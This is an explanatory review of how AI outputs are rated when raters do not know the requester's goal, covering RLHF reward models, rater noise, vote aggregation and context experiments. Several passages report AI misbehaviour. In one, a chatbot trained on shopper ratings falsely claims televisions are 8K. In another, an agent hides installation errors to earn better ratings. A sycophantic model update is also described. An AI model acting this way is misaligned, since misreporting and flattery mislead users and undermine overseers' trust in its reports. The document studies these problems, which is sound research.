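# Rating AI outputs without knowing what the requester wanted

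## What does a rater see, and what is missing?

Developers of AI assistants rely on ratings to compare their systems and train new ones. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reads a request and one or more responses, then judges how good the responses are. Often the rater sees nothing else, and so doesn't know the requester's purpose or circumstances, such as a deadline or a health condition, unless the request mentions them.

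*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the request "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose one assistant replies with a warm, well-organised account of antioxidants and mental alertness, and another with four flat sentences, the first of which warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure. The first response probably serves a healthy requester better, but a requester with high blood pressure needs the second, and the first could harm them. A rater can't tell from the request which of these people is asking.

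In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two responses, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. These choices tend to be more stable over time than judgments of whether a response is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes in which raters judged both responses bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

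Ratings also shape the models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known early account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how a team at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each request, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The team used those pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response raters would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 produced new responses, the reward model scored them, and the team trained GPT-3 to produce responses that scored higher.

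The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a request x. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If 70 percent of raters prefer one response to another, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The function has two inputs, the request and the response. The requester's blood pressure is not one of them, so the reward model has to put the two coffee responses in the same order whoever is asking.

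Developers also use automated judges, which are language models prompted or trained to rate responses. A judge that receives only the request and the responses has the same incomplete text as a human rater.

### What the request leaves out

The requester's intent is what the response should achieve, whether or not the request states it. Context is the information about intent, background and constraints that the request omits. Malaviya and colleagues sort context into the scope of the query and the attributes of the person. In their examples, someone learning Flask, a toolkit for building websites, may want it for a job or for a hobby, and someone baking a first pumpkin pie may have to avoid gluten, feed twelve people or finish within the hour. Prior knowledge also matters. In a later summary for general readers, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that an explanation of transformers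 that suits a language researcher may not suit a student of electrical engineering.

The rater may also not see the earlier conversation. "What is the best team in the league?" makes sense between two people who have been discussing one league, but a rater who sees only that line cannot answer it. The rater also doesn't usually learn what happened afterwards, such as whether the pie set or the website ran.

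A missing goal is the easiest of these gaps to close, since one sentence from the requester ("I have high blood pressure") could supply it. But a rater who knows the goal may still be unable to tell whether the response will achieve it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a simulated shop. A language model played the customer, and a chatbot that could see the product details gave advice. The customer knew the requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see those details and rated the chatbot before finding out whether the purchase met it. The researchers scored the actual outcome separately: −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and, for a suitable product, the shop's lowest price for one divided by the price the customer paid. As they trained a chatbot on the immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the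 outcome score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did.

A rater may also lack expertise, which knowing more about the requester would not supply. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), untrained crowdworkers and trained experts rated empathic replies on 21 measures, and the crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of them. Agreement between the two groups was low, with a median kappa of 0.33. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. The paper's explanation is that the crowdworkers had no training in the frameworks that experts use. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate training from other differences between the groups.

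A rater can also have more than one of these gaps at once. A rater who learns that the coffee drinker has high blood pressure still needs to know how caffeine affects it.

### Where polish ends and usefulness begins

Surface polish means the qualities a rater can see in a response without knowing the goal, such as fluency, formatting, tone, length and apparent confidence. Intent fulfilment is how far the response achieves what the requester wanted. A rater who knows the goal may still prefer polish, so a vote for the more polished response is not enough to show that the rater didn't know the goal.

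Malaviya and colleagues, who later tested what raters do once they have the context, draw a similar line when classifying the reasons raters give. They count clarity, conciseness, style, formatting, tone and length as surface-level criteria, and relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail and fit with the context as content-level. This is a reasonable rule for sorting thousands of comments, but it cannot be exact, because their own list of things a requester may have left unsaid includes style, tone, format and length.

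Formatting is hard to classify as intent fulfilment or polish because its importance depends on what the requester needs. For a requester who has to show a summary on a screen to a committee in ten minutes, headings and short bullet points are a large part of what is needed, and a response in dense paragraphs fails however accurate it is. Another requester may want to paste the same summary into a letter of condolence, where bullet points would be inappropriate. The same formatting is part of intent fulfilment for the first requester and polish at best for the second. Length works the same way. When a request says "in two paragraphs or less", a rater who counts paragraphs is checking whether the response did what the requester asked.

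A rater who gives "better formatted" as a reason has not necessarily been misled by appearances. But without knowing the requester's goal, neither the rater nor anyone reading the comment can tell.

### How common underspecified requests are

A request is underspecified when its best answer depends on context it does not give. To estimate how often this happens, Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models: 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, 645 from AlpacaEval, 300 from ExpertQA, 78 from KIWI and 57 from MT-Bench. They developed a set of labels and had a language model, GPT-4o, apply them. A query could receive more than one label.

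| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Several detailed answers would be valid | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |
| Closed-ended | Calls for one specific, short answer | What is the capital of France? | 27.46% |
| Subjective | Depends on opinion or personal values | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Incomplete | Lacks information essential to any answer | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
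| Ambiguous | Has more than one possible reading | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |

The labelling is rough. The shares for open-ended and closed-ended queries add up to more than 100 percent, so GPT-4o gave some queries both labels, even though the two look like opposites. The headline figure of 76 percent for open-ended queries may also overstate the problem, because such queries can be harmless. A schoolchild and a pharmacist who ask how antibiotics work would ideally get different answers, but one clear explanation at a middle level would serve many people. The incomplete and subjective queries, each a little under a fifth of the sample, are more worrying for raters.

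In a second, more relevant count, Malaviya and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each query needed further context before anyone could answer it. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53 percent. In a narrower human check that followed, 251 people reviewed follow-up questions the models had written for 154 of those queries and judged about 76 percent of the questions important. This supports the view that the missing facts matter where the models found them missing, but it does not confirm that 53 percent of the queries needed more context.

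Human raters working on real customer requests reported much less trouble. The InstructGPT contractors marked 7.9 percent of the test requests as having unclear intent, even though half of those requests were 49 tokens or shorter (a token is a word or part of one). This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, because the two come from different requests and measure different things. The contractors would probably have marked the coffee question as clear, since anyone can understand it and the only doubt is about the person the answer has to be right for.

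### Who does the rating

InstructGPT relied mostly on outside raters, people who had not made the requests. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the roughly 33,000 requests used to train the reward model, 80 percent came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors wrote the rest. The instructions for the final evaluations told contractors to reward a response for "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". They also warned against responses that assume extra context, and gave a test for borderline cases: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" helping with this task? A contractor who applies that test is standing in for the requester. This works well enough when the two want the same thing, but a contractor with normal blood pressure who applies it to the coffee responses will pick the wrong one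 for some of the people who ask.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors "are not the users who generated the prompts" and could misread what those users intended. They told contractors to skip requests where the task was very unclear. They also stopped asking whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how someone would use the response.

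InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, but the customers took no part, so this figure doesn't show whether the contractors agreed with them. During hiring, candidates ranked sample responses, and the researchers favoured those whose rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75 percent agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) accordingly treats the contractors as an extension of the designers' judgment.

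Researchers still use outside raters. In a small check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts saw a prompt and two anonymous responses and chose between them. Annotators for the search system in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) see the query, the candidate responses, retrieved reference notes and an analysis of the searcher's intent. The model being trained produces that analysis, so if it misreads the searcher, the annotator receives the same misreading as background.

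In Anthropic's early data on helpfulness, by contrast, the rater was also the requester. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers wrote their own messages, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one before continuing the conversation. Their instructions were to ask themselves whether a response was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me".

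Still, these requesters were paid, and some may have had little need for what they asked for. Anthropic sent its regular workers suggestions for things to try, such as having the model summarise a text in exactly two bullet points or rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper. A worker who follows such a suggestion knows exactly what the request says, but may have no use for the result and so may not discover that it falls short. Writing the request also did not make people check the answers. The crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking them.

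Public arenas come closer to ordinary use. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, receives responses from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million by April 2025. The rater is the requester, so they know the goal, the constraints and what prompted the question. But they usually vote straight after reading, before they have seen how well the response works in practice, and some visitors presumably come to try out the models rather than to get something done.

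Laboratories now mix several kinds of rater and publish little about the mixture. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update in spring 2025, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on reward signals from various sources. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who rate responses to their own requests. OpenAI believed that the update's several changes had together weakened a "primary reward signal" that had kept the model's tendency to flatter and agree in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It did not say who or what supplied the primary signal. Although these users knew their own goals, OpenAI said that such ratings can sometimes favour the more agreeable response.

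The most recent laboratory document, Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is vaguer. Anthropic states that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not say whether those workers write the requests they rate, as their predecessors did in 2022.

The rater may also be someone other than the requester. Of the 3,580 queries that Malaviya and colleagues examined, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the person who types a request also judges the responses. Once one of these queries enters a benchmark, a contractor or an automated judge rates new responses to it and can't ask the requester, the only person who knew what it was for.

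## Why would not knowing the goal favour polish?

A rater who doesn't know what the requester wanted can still see which response reads better. If polish is easy to judge and fit to the goal is hard to judge, a sensible rater will rely more on polish, even if they value it no more than other people do. Economists worked out the arithmetic in the 1970s for employers who see an applicant's test score but not the applicant's skill.

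Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, treat an applicant's score as skill plus random error. The employer's best estimate of skill is then a weighted average of the applicant's score and the average for the applicant's group. The weight on the score is the variance of skill divided by the sum of the variances of skill and error. If the score is very noisy, the estimate stays close to the group average whatever the score is, as Fang and Moro (2010) explain in their survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*.

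### A rational rater who cannot see fit clearly

The same rule applies to a rater who compares two responses, A and B. Suppose that A's true advantage, in value to the requester, is

F + wS,

where F is A's advantage in fit to the goal, S is its advantage in polish, and w is how much the requester values polish. The rater sees S exactly but sees only F plus noise. Let F have mean 0 and variance s across pairs, and let the noise have mean 0 and variance t. Both follow normal distributions, and F, S and the noise are independent of one another. The rater's best estimate of A's advantage is then

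s/(s + t) × (observed fit) + wS.

Noise shrinks the weight on fit, but polish keeps its full weight because the rater sees it perfectly.

Suppose s = 1 and w = 0.5, and response A fits the goal better by 1 while B is more polished by 1. An informed rater (t = 0) puts A ahead by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If not knowing the goal adds noise with a variance of 3, the weight on fit falls to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Impressions of fit vary between raters but average out to the true value of 1 over many raters, so A's average estimated lead is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. B is now ahead by 0.25, although neither the responses nor the value raters place on polish has changed.

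| Noise variance (t) | Weight on fit | A's average lead | Share of raters who pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 28% |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 9% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of real raters. They also apply to the worst kind of pair, in which the more polished response fits the goal less well. In many pairs the more polished response also fits better, and the rater picks it whether or not they know the goal. If one response in every pair is more polished by 1 and fit varies as above, an informed rater picks the more polished response 69 percent of the time, and a rater with t = 3 picks it 84 percent of the time.

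The uninformed rater in this model isn't making a mistake, because the rater is right on average about all the pairs that look alike, though wrong on average about the pairs in which A fits better by 1. Aigner and Cain stress the same point about employers. An employer who pays each worker the best estimate of their productivity is right on average about workers with a given score, but underpays some and overpays others.

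Telling such raters to ignore polish would not help. With t = 3, a rater who follows the best estimate picks responses worth 0.58 more, on average, than the ones they reject. A rater who goes only by the noisy impression of fit gains just 0.40, because polish has some value and is the one thing the rater can see clearly. A rater who knew the goal would gain 0.90.

All this depends on raters realising how unreliable their impression of fit is. Suppose a rater with t = 3 gives that impression a weight of 1, as if it were fully reliable. This rater picks the more polished response only 60 percent of the time, less often than the informed rater. So not knowing the goal can raise or lower the share of votes that go to polish, depending on whether raters discount what they can't judge well.

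Experiments on perception suggest that people discount noisy cues, though imperfectly. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, participants judged depth from two cues and immediately gave one less weight when the experimenters made it noisier. Participants in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* also gave a noisy cue less weight, but still relied on it more than an ideal observer would. If raters behave the same way, they should shift toward polish, but less than the formula predicts. However, these were quick sensory judgments, and comparing two pages of advice is slower and more deliberate.

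### When polish is a clue to fit

The calculation so far treats polish and fit as unrelated. In practice a rater may believe that a carefully written response is also more likely to be a useful one. Suppose that a polish advantage of S comes, on average, with a fit advantage of bS. This takes the place of the group average in Aigner and Cain's formula. Writing k for the weight on observed fit, s/(s + t), where s is now the variance in fit that polish does not predict, the estimate becomes

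k × (observed fit) + (w + (1 − k)b) × S.

With b = 0.4 and t = 3, the weight on polish rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and B's average lead in the example grows from 0.25 to 0.55. An informed rater has k = 1 and so doesn't use polish as a clue. A rater who doesn't know the goal will favour polish even if they give it no value in itself (w = 0), because they use it to judge something they can't see. But b may be negative if smooth writing tends to cover for weak content. At b = −0.4, the weight on polish drops to 0.2, and A regains a lead of 0.05.

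The value of b probably depends on what the rater is comparing. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with length. Within a single question, all six judges tended to give longer answers higher scores, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74, because answers that covered more of the marking criteria were also longer. This pattern did not hold across writers. One model's answers were about 230 characters long and another's about 520, yet their average scores were almost the same, 0.875 and 0.868. A rater who compares two different models is in the second situation, where length did not predict the score.

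Polished prose may also be losing whatever value it had as a clue to quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that in manuscripts written with the help of language models, complex language often accompanied weak research contributions. A rater who learned to trust good writing when it took effort to produce, and who still trusts it, is setting b too high. This error would push ratings toward polish even further than the rational model does.

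Raters may also fill the gap by imagining a typical requester. The group average in the formula then becomes the fit advantage for that person. If the typical requester is like the actual one, and A fits both better by 1, the average estimate in the example is 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as an informed rater's. If B fits the typical requester better by 1, the estimate is 0.25 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −1. Guessing therefore works well for typical requesters and badly for unusual ones. For the coffee question in the previous section, a rater who pictures someone with normal blood pressure will favour the warm response. That preference comes from the imagined reader, so if most people who asked about coffee had high blood pressure, the same habit would favour the plain warning.

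*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates a wrong guess about the requester from poor judgment of the responses. In its model, the rater infers an intent from the request and then judges the responses against it. The rater's error in estimating how much better one response is than another is at most the error they would make even with the right context, plus the change in their estimate when the guessed context replaces the right one.

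Suppose the plain coffee response is really better by 5 points for a requester with high blood pressure. A rater who knew about the condition but underestimated the effect of caffeine might put it ahead by 3, an error of 2. If the same rater pictures a healthy person instead, they put the warm response ahead by 2, which adds 5 to the error and brings it to 7. Learning about the condition removes those 5 points but leaves the 2 that come from underestimating caffeine.

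### Adding up votes from different requesters

A reward model can fail to reflect people's needs even if every rater knows the goal perfectly. Suppose each requester in the coffee example votes on the responses to their own request. Sixty percent have normal blood pressure and value the warm response, X, at 6 and the plain warning, Y, at 5. The other 40 percent have high blood pressure and value X at 0 and Y at 8.

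X wins 60 percent of the comparisons, but its mean value is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6, while Y's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. A vote records which response someone preferred but not by how much, so the majority's mild preference for X outweighs the minority's serious need for Y. The reward model therefore scores X higher.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of this effect. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the ratings but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater was or what they needed. They write the value of response a in hidden context z as u(a, z). The probability p(a, b) that a beats b is then the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is larger than u(b, z), with ties counting as half. The Borda count of a response, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is its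 average probability of winning against the responses in the set:

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum of p(a, b) over all n responses b.

They prove that the scores from ordinary preference learning, the method described in the previous section, rank responses by Borda count.

The proof assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited votes, and pairs that come up equally often. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, and that training includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution. Real reward models have limited data and must generalise from one request to another, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

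*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of a version without the penalty. At the best-fitting scores, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

With only two responses, ranking by Borda count gives the same result as majority vote. With more, the other responses can change the result. For example, a third response, Z, might give the same warning as Y in clumsy prose. People with normal blood pressure prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while people with high blood pressure prefer Y to Z and Z to X. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the others. Y wins 40 percent against X and 100 percent against Z, an average of 70 percent, so the reward model now ranks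 Y first.

The voters are the same, and 60 percent of them still prefer X to Y. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict, then train on the verdicts. This gives a different voting rule, which ranks responses by how many pairs they win, and X comes first again.

Pooling can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual distributions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by mean value if hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and identically distributed across responses. The coffee example breaks this condition because high blood pressure lowers the value of one response and raises the value of the other.

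They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by mean value from comparisons alone. Suppose the people with high blood pressure in the example valued Y at 0.5 instead of 8. Everyone would still vote the same way, but the mean value of Y would fall to 3.2, so X, at 3.6, would be better on average. Both versions produce identical votes, so collecting more votes wouldn't show which version is true.

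*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) offers some reassurance when people are less consistent. It assumes that voters are more likely to pick the response they like less when the difference is small, so the vote shares carry some information about strength of feeling. It proves that the best achievable mean value is then at most (β/2 × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)))² times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how sharply choices follow differences in value. The limit is about 1.2 at β = 1 and 6.4 at β = 5, so the guarantee weakens as voters become more consistent.

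Not knowing the goal favours polish because a fluent, well-organised general answer is acceptable to nearly everyone, while an answer built around one particular need may be excellent for a few people and useless to the rest. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism of Borda count is that broad, moderate approval can beat strong support from part of the population, which gives bland responses an advantage.

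Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a simple version of this in simulation. Each option had a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth a to everybody. The rest were worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half, so their mean value was also a. Ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed Borda count. The option at 0.7, which everyone finds fairly good, has a Borda count of 0.8, while the option at 0.9 has only 0.5, despite its higher mean value.

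Borda count favours polish only to the extent that many requesters mildly like polish and fewer strongly need fit. This seems likely for open-ended requests, but it is an assumption about requesters and does not follow from the theorem. If most requesters slightly preferred plain text and a minority badly needed careful formatting, Borda count would favour plain text. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be sensible, since, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

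On the coffee question, a single uninformed rater could do better than the requesters themselves. Pitis and colleagues describe an ideal rater who weighs each possible intent by its probability and picks the response with the higher expected value. That rater would choose Y, the warning, because its expected value is 6.2, compared with 3.6 for the other response. But the rater would have to think of blood pressure, know roughly how common the problem is and judge how much is at stake.

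Hidden context leaves traces in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They used Anthropic's early ratings, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and estimated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for harmlessness, but 0.53 when they mixed the two without labelling which was which. A low share suggests that something is missing but doesn't show what it is.

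### Raters who cannot see what the system did

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who knows the goal but sees only part of the system's behaviour and relies on beliefs about the rest. In the main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the errors. A rater who tends to assume that the agent never tried will rate a hidden failure above a visible one, so training rewards the agent for hiding its failures.

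Their central theorem compares a system that gets the best possible ratings but doesn't perform best with one that performs best but doesn't get the best possible ratings. If the same behaviour always produces the same observations, the first system must show at least one of two faults relative to the second. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the first system's performance by more, which makes it look better. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the first system's performance by less, but its real performance is worse because it spends effort on making a good impression. For example, an agent overjustifies when, to prove that an installation worked, it fills the log with detail the user would rather not read.

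Telling the rater the goal again would change nothing here, because the rater lacks the hidden error message, not the goal. The rating can look like a preference for polish because a clean log is a kind of polish. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a suitable remedy, which is to estimate what the rater believed the system had done and interpret the rating accordingly. Its example is a robot hand that stops in front of a ball, so that the person watching believes the hand has grasped it. Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shoppers rated a chatbot before learning what they had bought, argue that uncertainty about the future causes the same kind of problem as an obstructed view.

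In the formula for the rational rater, not knowing the goal and not being able to check the result both add noise to the observed fit, and the two can't be told apart from the ratings alone. Suppose that, of the total noise variance t = 3 in the example, 2 comes from not knowing the goal and 1 from not being able to check the result. Supplying the goal cuts t to 1, which turns B's average lead of 0.25 into a tie. A leads only if the rater can also check the result. So if context changes ratings only a little in an experiment, the raters may still lack something else.

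### What would tell the explanations apart

Ratings from people who don't know the goal could differ from informed ratings in at least four ways, only one of which is a shift toward polish.

| Possibility | What raters do without the goal | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More noise, no bias | They make more random errors | Win rates move toward 50 percent, whichever response was ahead |
| Higher ratings across the board | They give both responses the benefit of the doubt | Scores drop once raters know the goal, but the order of the responses stays the same |
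| A default requester | They judge on behalf of someone they consider typical | Their ratings match those of raters who learn that the requester is typical |
| A real shift to polish | They give polish more weight relative to fit | Across pairs that differ in fit, the more polished response wins more often |

Random errors are easy to mistake for a shift to polish. In the pair where A fits better and B is more polished, informed raters never choose B, so random errors alone will raise B's share of the votes. They can't raise it above one half, but a shift to polish can. Looking at many pairs also helps distinguish the two. If the more polished response wins 69 percent of comparisons with informed raters, random errors should lower that figure, and a shift to polish should raise it.

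To detect the shift, an experimenter also needs pairs of responses that differ in fit as well as polish, and the more polished response must not always be the better fit. Comparing a response with a copy improved only in style could give the wrong answer. A rater who knows the goal can see that both versions fit it equally well, so polish decides every vote. A rater with t = 3 who doesn't know the goal will sometimes imagine a difference in fit, and by the formula picks the polished version only 88 percent of the time.

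A tendency to rate every response higher would show up only in separate scores, because it cancels out in a pairwise comparison. The possibility that raters imagine a typical requester is harder to rule out, because the polished response often suits that person too, which makes the coffee example a poor test. A better test would use a request where the typical requester needs the plainer response, such as a command to paste into a terminal. A rater who imagines the typical requester would then choose the plain response, while a rater who relies on polish would not.

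Employers face a similar problem when they can't observe workers' productivity. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, reasoned that if firms use education as a stand-in for productivity, then as they get to know their workers, education should affect pay less and harder-to-see traits should affect it more. Data on young American men supported this, with aptitude test scores as one of the harder-to-see traits. A similar test for raters would be to tell them the goal and check whether polish then affects their ratings less and fit affects them more. In the basic example, polish counts for twice as much as fit when t = 3 and half as much when t = 0.

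A rater who simply likes polish more than the requester does should still favour it after learning the goal. Time pressure is another possible cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that rushed raters may fall back on superficial features, and that vague criteria such as "helpful" mean different things to different people. Comparing rushed contractors who don't know the goal with unhurried requesters who do would mix these causes together. A fair test gives both groups the same time, instructions and responses, and varies only what they know about the requester.

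## Do ratings change when raters are told the context?

Malaviya and colleagues had people and automated judges rate the same responses with and without context. Context changed which model the automated judges preferred in all three model pairs. It changed none of the human rankings, but the human sample was too small to rule out a sizeable shift.

### Inventing a requester

The researchers couldn't ask the people behind the 1,881 underspecified queries what they had meant, so they used language models to invent the missing context. The models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each query, each with a list of plausible answers. For a query about a five-day itinerary for Switzerland, one question was about the budget, with economy, mid-range and luxury as answers. The researchers kept only the questions that three models all rated important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked a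 consistent set of answers, one for each question. People who checked a sample of the answer lists judged about 90 percent of them realistic and 75 percent complete.

The experiment had three conditions:

- **No context.** The models responded to the bare query, and the raters saw only the query and the responses.
- **Context for raters only.** The models still saw only the query, but the raters also saw the follow-up questions and answers.
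- **Context for both.** The models wrote their responses with the questions and answers in front of them, and the raters saw them too.

The first two conditions isolate the effect of context on raters, because the models wrote both sets of responses without it. In the third condition, the responses change as well.

The models in each of the three pairs were neighbours on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large. Each pair was compared on 100 queries per condition, and three people rated each comparison, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Five automated judges also rated each pair. They came from a pool of seven models that included the two being compared, which were left out because judges tend to favour their own writing. All raters could declare a tie, and all gave a reason for their choice.

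### Raters agreed more, judges especially

The experiment measured agreement as the average share of raters who chose the most popular option. Three people picking at random between the first response, the second and a tie would score 63 percent, because at least two of them would usually match by chance. Without context, the human raters scored between 66 and 71 percent, only a little above chance.

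Human agreement rose by 3 to 5 points when only the raters had the context, and by 3 to 9 points when the models had it too. Only one of these six gains was statistically significant, the 9-point gain for Claude and Llama when both raters and models had the context. The judges' gains ranged from 3 to 11 points and were all significant, though the judges had rated many more queries.

Human agreement was even higher, 77 to 83 percent, when one response met more of the invented requirements than the other. Malaviya and colleagues take this as a sign that the requirements gave raters something objective to judge by. They may be right, but these comparisons are also easier, and the no-context figures given for reference come from the judges, not the human raters.

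### Judges changed their minds about which model was better

The table gives the leader in each pair, with the percentage of queries that each model won. Ties account for the rest.

| Pair | Raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | People | Gemini, 49 to 40 | Gemini, 51 to 41 | GPT-4o, 53 to 33 |
| | Judges | Gemini, 53 to 39 | GPT-4o, 54 to 46 | GPT-4o, 68 to 32 |
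| Claude and Llama | People | Claude, 59 to 38 | Claude, 46 to 36 | Claude, 56 to 24 |
| | Judges | Claude, 47.4 to 47.1 | Llama, 55 to 45 | Claude, 75 to 24 |
| Gemma and Jamba | People | Jamba, 54 to 39 | Jamba, 50 to 37 | Gemma, 49 to 34 |
| | Judges | Gemma, 55 to 39 | Jamba, 53 to 47 | Gemma, 64 to 36 |

When only the raters were given context, the judges reversed all three rankings, although they had originally preferred Claude to Llama by so little that almost any change could have reversed that ranking. Human raters still preferred the same model in every pair. In the third condition, human raters reversed two rankings, preferring GPT-4o to Gemini and Gemma to Jamba. The models had written new responses for that condition, so these reversals probably show that GPT-4o and Gemma made better use of the context, and they are not evidence that the raters had misjudged the earlier responses.

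The human sample is too small to show that context matters to judges but not to people. The researchers dropped queries on which no choice had a majority, so the human percentages are based on only 80 to 93 queries in each condition. Without context, for instance, Gemini led GPT-4o by 40 wins to 33. If the votes in the two conditions are independent, the margin between two models would have to move by nearly 30 points to be distinguishable from chance. The judges' margins moved by 10 to 22 points, so people could have reacted just as strongly in any one pair without the experiment detecting it.

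Adding context also changed the judges' instructions. Without context, the prompt asked them which response was better. With context, it told them to check each follow-up answer against both responses and choose the one that "incorporates more of the constraints from the context". A judge who counts nine requirements will seldom find the two responses exactly equal, and the judges' ties fell from between 6 and 8 percent to below 1 percent. People's ties rose in two of the three pairs, from 4 to 18 percent for Claude and Llama. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see no reason to prefer one of two responses that both suit the requester well enough, while judges choose based on small differences.

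Although the judges agreed more with one another, they did not agree more with people. Judges and people agreed on the leader in two of the three pairs without context, but in only one when the raters alone had context.

### Did raters rely less on polish?

The evidence on polish comes from the reasons raters gave, which GPT-4o sorted into the surface-level and content-level criteria described earlier. Surface-level reasons were 5 to 7 percentage points less common when raters had the context. The argument in the previous section predicts a decrease, but several other explanations are possible.

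The most serious problem is that the human raters who had the context also did extra work. Before choosing, they marked whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer, which meant about 18 checks for nine questions and two responses. Raters without context went straight to their overall preference. Someone who has just made 18 checks is likely to mention one of them when asked for a reason, even if something else decided the choice. To separate the effect of context from the effect of the checks, the experiment would have needed a group that worked through a checklist of similar length with no information about the requester, with items such as whether each claim is accurate and each step is clear.

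The sorting of reasons adds to the problem, because it counted "context adherence" as a content-level reason, which only raters who have context can give. Suppose 30 of 100 raters without context explain their choice by style. With context, five of them make the same choice but write that the response suited a beginner. The share of surface-level reasons falls by five points, though no vote has changed. The human votes in the experiment are compatible with something like this, since the rankings stayed the same while the reasons shifted.

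The votes aren't enough to settle the question, because Malaviya and colleagues didn't measure how polished the responses were. A checklist could even favour length, which is one kind of polish, because neither model was given the requirements in the second condition and a longer response would probably meet more of them by luck.

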